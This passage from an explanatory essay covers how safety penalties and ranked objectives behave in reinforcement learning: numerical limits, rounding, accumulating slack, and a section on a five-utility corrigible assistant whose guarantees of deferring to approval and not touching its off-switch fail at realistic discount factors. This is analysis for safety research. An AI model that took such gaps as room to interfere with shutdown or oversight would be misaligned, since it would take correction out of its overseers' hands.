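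*Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves, as its main result, that every sufficiently large finite penalty yields controllers that are both safe and optimal, so in exact arithmetic no penalty is too large. But when Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid with a lava square, they found that small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones made the agent take longer to learn.

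### Alexander's two buttons

These bounds assume a finite process, or at least a limit on how long the agent has to wait. Alexander argues that a million is not as good as infinity using an environment with no such limit. A red button gives a reward of 1 at every press. A blue button gives an infinite reward at its 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th presses, and so on through the powers of 2, and nothing at the others. The agent should press blue whenever it has time to reach the next infinite reward, because no finite number of red presses can match it.

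Now replace the infinite reward by 1,000,000. After press 2ʲ, the next payment is 2ʲ presses away:

| Blue presses so far | Presses to the next payment | Red would pay meanwhile | Better choice with 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁸ = 262,144 | 262,144 | 262,144 | Blue |
| 2¹⁹ = 524,288 | 524,288 | 524,288 | Blue |
| 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | Red |
| 2²¹ = 2,097,152 | 2,097,152 | 2,097,152 | Red |

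The replacement starts to give the wrong answer between presses 2²⁰ and 2²¹, where red yields 48,576 more than blue. Looking further ahead doesn't help blue, because each later wait for the same reward is twice as long as the one before. Raising the replacement to a billion only delays the error to press 2³⁰.

The error would be easy to miss when comparing the two buttons' total rewards. By press 2²⁴, blue has given 25 million units in total, so always pressing blue stays ahead of always pressing red until about the 25 millionth press. An agent should have switched to red long before then if blue's rewards are a million units each, but should never switch if they are infinite.

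Discounting makes the error occur earlier. With γ = 0.99, the agent stops pressing blue after press 1,024, because the next million is then worth about 34, less than the roughly 100 that the red presses before it are worth.

A critic could let the payment grow, so that press 2ʲ pays 1,000,000 × 2ʲ and blue remains the better choice at every stage. Alexander replies that this merely writes the correct behaviour into the reward, which is possible only because we understand the two buttons completely, and that doing so would soon become intractable in environments where general intelligence is useful. *ROSARL* weakens this reply a little, because its agent estimates the penalty from its own experience. But those estimates assume that the task ends within some expected number of steps, and the waits between blue payments have no upper limit.

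### Nayebi's five weighted goals

A more ambitious use of real weights concerns corrigibility, the property of an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI assistant five separate utility functions, called heads:

- U₁ rewards waiting for human approval before acting.
- U₂ penalises changes to people's ability to switch the assistant off.
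- U₃ rewards truthful messages.
- U₄ penalises actions with a large or irreversible impact.
- U₅ is the ordinary task reward, which lies between −B and B.

The paper calls the combination lexicographic, but the assistant maximises a single weighted sum, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, with decreasing positive weights. Its priorities therefore depend on three conditions on those weights:

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5 .$$

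Here |c_min| is the size of the smallest non-zero impact penalty. Like the bound on w, the third condition requires the smallest possible difference at the higher level to outweigh the largest possible difference at the lower one.

If B is 1 and |c_min| is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. Waiting instead of acting without approval raises U₁ from −1 to 1, which adds 68 to the weighted sum. Truthfulness, impact and the task can together change the sum by at most 44 + 21 + 2 = 67, so waiting scores higher by at least 1. Nayebi proves that under these conditions, every optimal policy in a single round waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimises its impact.

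Learned heads and imperfect planning use up the remaining margins. For these weights, the three margins are 1 for waiting, 21 for truthfulness and 0.1 for impact. Let E be the planner's shortfall from the best achievable score plus four times the largest error in the learned sum. The probability of a violation is then at most

$$E\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{21}+\frac{1}{0.1}\right)\approx 11\,E .$$

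With E = 0.01, the bound is about 11 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the narrow margin for impact.

Over several rounds, a single choice can also affect everything that follows. The proof allows for the worst case, in which one correct decision turns every later reward from the best possible to the worst possible. Each margin therefore has to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max},\qquad B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5 .$$

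This requirement is very hard to meet. The margin for impact is at most α₄, and B_max is more than 4α₄ because the three weights above α₄ are larger. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. With γ = 0.99, each margin would have to exceed 198 times B_max, but no margin can exceed twice B_max.

The appendix gives a higher limit of 1/3 when |c_min| is 1, on the grounds that the designer can raise α₄. But raising α₄ requires raising the three weights above it, which also raises B_max. For a larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but this helps only if it limits later rewards without also shrinking the present margin. The 2025 text also proposes, as future work, schemes that widen the gaps as γ approaches 1. Multiplying every weight by the same factor can't achieve this, because it multiplies both sides of the requirement by that factor.

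The multi-round theorem as stated applies only to an assistant that values a reward one round later at less than a ninth of the same reward now, so it does not cover a weighted assistant with γ = 0.99. This does not show that such an assistant would misbehave, since the worst case may never occur in a real task.

Where the theorem does apply, an assistant with perfect heads and a perfect planner never commits a violation, over any finite number of rounds. With errors, the bound on the probability of a violation over T rounds is proportional to

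$$1+\gamma^{-1}+\gamma^{-2}+\cdots+\gamma^{-(T-1)} .$$

This sum grows exponentially with T, because a violation at round t lowers the discounted total by only about γᵗ times the margin. A planner can therefore commit a late violation and still fall short of the optimum by only a small fixed amount. With γ = 0.05 and ten rounds, the sum is about 5 × 10¹¹. For weights close to 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, with |c_min| equal to 1, the combined error must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹³ for the bound to fall below 1, and a learned reward is unlikely to be that accurate.

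### Penalties too small to register

If a designer responds by making w extremely small, the opposite problem arises. Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used to train neural networks, keeps eight.

In the 32-bit format, the next number that can be represented after 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result halfway between the two, which the standard rounding rule rounds back down to 16,777,216. A running total of unit penalties that reaches this number therefore stays there, however many more penalties follow. In bfloat16, the total stops growing at 256.

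In the one-off choice, the smallest penalty that 32-bit arithmetic can subtract exactly from 1 is 2⁻²⁴, which keeps option A ahead for up to about 16.8 million steps. Halving the weight to double this horizon removes the penalty, because 1 − 2⁻²⁵ rounds back to 1. In bfloat16, the horizon is only 256 steps.

Even episodes of moderate length exceed it. The robot-navigation experiments of Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow up to 1,000 interactions. Nayebi mentions chats of about 4,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and contrasts them with agents that use tools for several hours. If each interaction or token counts as a step, the one-off choice requires these weights:

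| Steps | Weight must be below | 1 − w in 32-bit arithmetic | 1 − w in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | below 1 | rounds to 1 |
| 4,000 | 0.00025 | below 1 | rounds to 1 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | below 1 | rounds to 1 |
| 100 million | 0.00000001 | rounds to 1 | rounds to 1 |

When the penalty disappears, the tie-breaking robot still makes its deliveries but no longer has an incentive to avoid scuffing the shelves. The safety-first design can lose its delivery reward in the same way once the total includes some harm. Suppose a collision has a penalty of a billion and each delivery earns 1. Near a billion, 32-bit numbers are 64 apart, so a delivery after a collision doesn't change the total. If the program adds up a thousand deliveries first and then subtracts the billion, the deliveries do count, but as 1,024 instead of 1,000.

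The 32-bit format can store 10⁻³⁰ accurately, and the number is lost only when the program adds it to something much larger. 64-bit numbers, which keep 53 binary digits, raise the point at which adding 1 has no effect to about 9 × 10¹⁵. That is enough for counting steps, but it doesn't help much when a neural network estimates the total, because a network whose estimates are off by 1 per cent can't reliably detect a penalty of 10⁻⁸.

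Per-level aggregation prevents the crossing and also avoids the rounding loss between levels. In the one-off choice under the tie-breaking design, the program keeps option A's totals as the pair (1, −n) and never adds the two numbers together. The second total can be an integer counter, which doesn't round. A program that uses Laurent series also avoids the rounding loss between levels, because it stores only the coefficients and never needs a numerical value for ε.

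The same idea applies to learned values. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Giuseppi and Pietrabissa, 2020) adds a neural network for each constraint to a standard deep-learning algorithm, which then chooses actions by comparing the networks' outputs in order of priority. No network has to represent a large penalty and a tiny one in the same number. But two learned values almost never tie exactly, so a strict comparison would rarely reach the second level. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore defines lexicographic optimality with slack, which lets a policy fall short of the best value at each level by a chosen tolerance.

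## How much slack builds up when an algorithm solves one level at a time?

Over n steps, the total loss can reach n times the slack allowed at each decision. With discounting, it can reach 1/(1 − γ) times that slack. Slack is an ordinary positive number, so by the Archimedean property, enough copies of it add up to more than any fixed amount. The losses fall on the higher level, which the ranking was meant to protect. Algorithms still need some slack because they work with approximate values.

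### Value iteration with two levels

Value iteration is the standard way to calculate the values of a known decision process. It starts from a guess, such as 0 for every state, and improves it in sweeps. Each sweep sets the value of every state to the best available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the average current value of the next state. This multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so after n sweeps the largest error is at most γⁿ times its starting size.

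That is normally good enough, but with hyperreal rewards the remaining error can hide the lower level completely. Suppose a tie-breaking robot with γ = 0.99 can choose between two jobs. The quick job earns 1 at once and scuffs a shelf, so it is worth 1 − ε. The steady job earns 0.01 at every step forever without scuffing anything, so its discounted value is 1 and the robot should choose it. After n sweeps from a starting guess of 0, value iteration gives

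$$\text{quick job: } 1-\varepsilon,\qquad \text{steady job: } 1-0.99^{n}.$$

The steady job trails as long as 0.99ⁿ is larger than ε, which is true for every standard n. After 10,000 sweeps the error is only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, but that is still infinitely larger than ε. Writing the rewards as pairs doesn't help, because the first entries still differ by 0.99ⁿ, so the second entries are never compared.

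For the error to fall below ε, the number of sweeps must exceed

$$\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\gamma)} ,$$

which is about 99.5 ln(1/ε) when γ = 0.99. A real factor in the starting error or in the lower-level difference changes this by only a finite number of sweeps. The requirement is infinite, though far smaller than 1/ε. By transfer, that many sweeps would give the right answer, but no computer can carry them out. If a real weight of 10⁻⁶ stands in for ε, 1,375 sweeps are enough, and a weight of 10⁻¹² needs only twice as many.

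In a small, fully known process, a program can avoid the problem by solving the equations for each policy exactly, but larger processes need a different method.

### Solving the levels in turn

The usual remedy is to solve one level at a time, as Shakerinava and colleagues do in their proof that a best policy exists. The program runs value iteration on the top-level rewards alone until the values settle, keeps only the best actions in each state, and then does the same at the next level. In the example, both jobs have a top-level value of 1, so the first round keeps both and the second picks the one without the scuff.

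This works if the first round gives exact values. But after 1,000 sweeps, the steady job's top-level value is 0.99996, so a strict test discards the job. Learned values are also inexact, so the algorithm has to keep every action whose value is within some slack σ of the best.

Suppose each estimated value can be wrong by up to u. Two actions that really tie can then appear 2u apart, so σ has to be at least 2u. But an action that appears 2u worse than the best may really be 4u worse. If every inferior action is worse by more than 4u, the test keeps exactly the tied actions and the slack causes no loss. Otherwise, the agent may give up as much as 4u at a single decision for the sake of the lower level. An infinitesimal σ would prevent any real loss under a standard γ, but the test would then discard the steady job after any standard number of sweeps.

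### A hundredth at a time

Let σ be the loss the agent actually accepts at each step. Like a constant penalty, these losses add up to nσ over n undiscounted steps and to σ/(1 − γ) over an endless discounted episode. With σ = 0.01, the total is 10 over 1,000 undiscounted steps and 1 over an endless episode with γ = 0.99.

If the delivery reward is now discounted too, the robot that keeps postponing a delivery to reduce its battery penalty loses exactly the discounted total. Delivering now is worth 1 at the top level, and delivering one step later is worth 0.99. Waiting gives up 0.01, which is within the slack, so the robot waits to reduce the battery penalty at the lower level. It faces the same choice with the same numbers at every later step, so it never delivers and loses the full value of 1, although no single decision gave up more than 0.01. With a slack of 0.0099, it would deliver at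 once.

In the safety-first design, the loss is harm. Suppose a shortcut saves time but carries a 0.01 chance of a collision at each step, and each collision has a penalty of 1. The robot accepts each step, and the expected number of collisions over 100 undiscounted steps is one. Yet it refuses option A in the one-off choice, because there the same harm comes all at once and exceeds the slack.

In the tie-breaking design, slack favours safety, because it lets the agent give up some task performance to reduce harm. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use slack this way in an extended abstract on the negative side effects of a machine's actions. Their agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback and reduces them within a permitted loss on its main task. If that loss accumulates, the robot does less of its job, which is usually easier to notice and correct than a gradual increase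 in harm.

### Choosing the slack from the total

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, start from the total. If D is the largest loss that the designer will accept at some level, each decision may give up at most

$$\sigma=(1-\gamma)\,D .$$

The discounted sum of the losses is then at most σ/(1 − γ), which is D. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the slack per decision is 0.0001. In the delivery problem, waiting gives up 0.01, more than this slack allows, so the robot delivers immediately. For an undiscounted episode of n steps, the slack per decision is D/n, so the designer must again know n in advance.

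The proof covers endless episodes with γ below 1. It measures the loss at each level against the best value available with the actions the higher levels still allow. D therefore limits the top level's loss against the true optimum, but it doesn't limit the value the second level loses because of the top level's restrictions.

The proof also assumes that the values at the higher levels have converged. If they are still wrong by up to u, an action that appears to be within σ of the best can be as much as σ + 2u worse than the best, and the total loss can reach D + 2u/(1 − γ). With D = 0.01 and u = 0.0001, the loss can reach 0.03, three times the intended limit.

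The designer can stay within D and keep every tied action only if u is at most (1 − γ)D/4, which is 0.000025 here. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can be as large as 100, and value iteration needs about 1,500 sweeps to become that accurate. A computer with a complete model of a small task can do this easily. A neural network would have to estimate values of up to 100 with an error of one part in four million, which seems out of reach in most applications.

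Wray and colleagues also let the order of priorities depend on the state. In their driving example, the car gives priority to minimising travel time while the driver is attentive, and to minimising the strain of manual driving once the driver is tired. The slack is ten seconds of expected travel time. When the order varies between states, the convergence proof also assumes that the group of states with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. The researchers tested the algorithm on road maps of ten cities and measured its computing time. For New York, with 3,608 states, it took about four and a half hours on an ordinary processor and nine minutes on a graphics processor. In these tests, they didn't compare the time the car actually loses with the ten seconds allowed.

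### Equal limits and unequal losses

An equal limit on every decision is safe but stricter than necessary. With D = 1 and γ = 0.99, the rule allows a loss of 0.01 at every step but forbids a single loss of 0.5, even if the agent loses nothing at any other step. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) reports an earlier finding that limits on individual decisions can lead to policies arbitrarily worse than the best one.

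They instead limit the expected total loss from the starting state, so the slack cannot build up beyond that limit. The best policy may then have to choose at random. In their example, one route has costs of 0 at the first level and 1 at the second, and the other 1 and 0. If the total slack at the first level is 0.3, the best policy takes the second route with probability 0.3, which gives expected costs of 0.3 and 0.7. A policy that never randomises has to take the first route, which gives a second-level cost of 1.

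Miura and colleagues compare the two approaches on a simulated racetrack, a search for survivors and a route-planning problem for hybrid cars. As they increase the slack, the costs under the limit on single decisions tend to jump or fluctuate, while those under the total limit change more smoothly. On one racetrack, the car never gave up any time for the other aims under the limit on single decisions.

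### Learning with ranked objectives

All of these methods assume a known model of the task. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to estimate values from experience, which makes some tolerance even harder to avoid. Wray and colleagues trace ranked objectives in decision processes to Mitten (1974) and Sobel (1975), and their use in reinforcement learning to Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998). The 1998 paper used a minimum value for a criterion, so that the criterion takes priority only until it reaches that minimum.

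*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) develops two families of algorithms. The first learns a value for each action at each level and filters the actions in order of priority, much like the level-by-level procedure. It has to list every candidate action, so it suits tasks with a limited number of actions. The second adjusts a policy directly and can handle continuous actions such as steering angles. Tercan and Prabhu's *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines further weaknesses of methods based on minimum values and proposes an alternative that also adjusts the policy directly.

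*LPPG-RL* is designed to remove the need to choose tolerances. It calculates a gradient for each objective, which is the change in the policy's parameters that raises that objective's return fastest. It then rules out every direction that would, to a first approximation, reduce a higher-priority objective's return, and takes the remaining direction closest to the lowest-priority objective's gradient. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (−1, 1). Following the task gradient would reduce safety, so the algorithm removes the −1 component and moves in the direction (0, 1).

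The default tolerance for a fall in the higher returns is zero, but small losses can still build up during training because a straight-line approximation ignores the curvature of the safety return. If the curvature is 1, a step of length 0.01 in the direction (0, 1) can reduce safety by 0.00005, and 10,000 such steps can reduce it by 0.5. The paper's convergence theorem avoids this by limiting the step size, but the limit is proportional to the rate at which the step improves each higher objective. In the direction (0, 1), that rate is zero for safety, so the theorem allows no step.

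In practice, the algorithm also trains on randomly chosen subproblems. With three objectives, about a third of the updates use only the highest-priority one, a third use the top two, and a third use all three. This gives the algorithm regular chances to recover performance lost on the higher-priority objectives.

The main tests use a small map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. Episodes last at most 100 steps, and γ is 0.99. The agent's priorities, from highest to lowest, are to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle, and reach the goal. The table gives average returns over ten training runs, with standard deviations. LPA is Tercan and Prabhu's method, and LPPO belongs to Skalse and colleagues' second family.

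| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 ± 0 | −19 ± 1 | 714 ± 52 |
| LPPO | 100 ± 0 | −20 ± 1 | 740 ± 13 |
| *LPPG-RL* without subproblems | 100 ± 0 | −12 ± 17 | 704 ± 164 |
| *LPPG-RL* | 98 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 | 427 ± 58 |

Only the full method reliably avoids the obstacle, and it gives up much of the goal reward to do so. Yet a strict lexicographic comparison of these averages would rank it last, because it scores 98 instead of 100 on the highest priority. *LPPG-RL* attributes the difference to random exploration that remains after limited training, and still counts the objective as achieved. That is sensible, but it allows a slack of at least 2 points when judging the results. In the two tests with a second goal, the scores for staying on the map are 96 and 97.

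A second experiment trains a simulated humanoid to stay upright, move forward and save effort, in that order of priority. Compared with a standard algorithm that adds the three rewards together, *LPPG-RL* raises the average forward reward from 62 to 108 and cuts the effort penalty from 27 to 16. The reward for staying upright falls from 571 to 543, which at 5 points per step means the humanoid stays up for about 109 steps instead of 114. This difference is smaller than the variation between the five runs, so it may be chance, but the result gives no evidence that the ranking protected the top level.

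### Slack in worst-step planning

The planning method of Zhang and colleagues combines worst-step and summed costs. It solves the objectives in order, and in every state and at every step it keeps the actions whose expected cost is within a fixed slack of the best. The method does not discount costs, so with the 200-step limit from their grid tests, a slack of 0.01 can raise the expected cost at a level by as much as 2.

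Slack can build up even under the worst-step cost, where repeated penalties don't add up, because each decision may raise the episode's expected worst cost by another 0.01. On the grid, where the two gateways have costs of 30 and 90, an increase of 2 corresponds to a one-in-thirty chance of using the worse gateway.

Zhang and colleagues give no limit on this accumulated loss. In a second test, the robot has to visit several squares in a set order and avoid another, while minimising first the worst single cost and then the total cost. The robot again goes through the lower-cost gateway, but the test doesn't measure how much the slack raised the expected worst cost.

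### The missing measurement

None of these papers' experiments measures how the loss at a higher level grows with episode length. Miura and colleagues vary the slack, while *LPPG-RL* and Zhang and colleagues use only one step limit in their grid tests. The closest theoretical result is a bound in *LPPG-RL* on how much one training update can change each return. The loss that the bound allows has a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by about 100 if all else stays the same.

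The totals nσ and σ/(1 − γ) are therefore worst cases, and nobody has shown how close trained agents come to them. The delivery problem reaches its worst case because the lower level gains from waiting at every step. The loss could be much smaller where such gains are rare. Researchers could test this by keeping the slack fixed, training agents on longer and longer episodes of the same task, and recording the higher-level return at each length.
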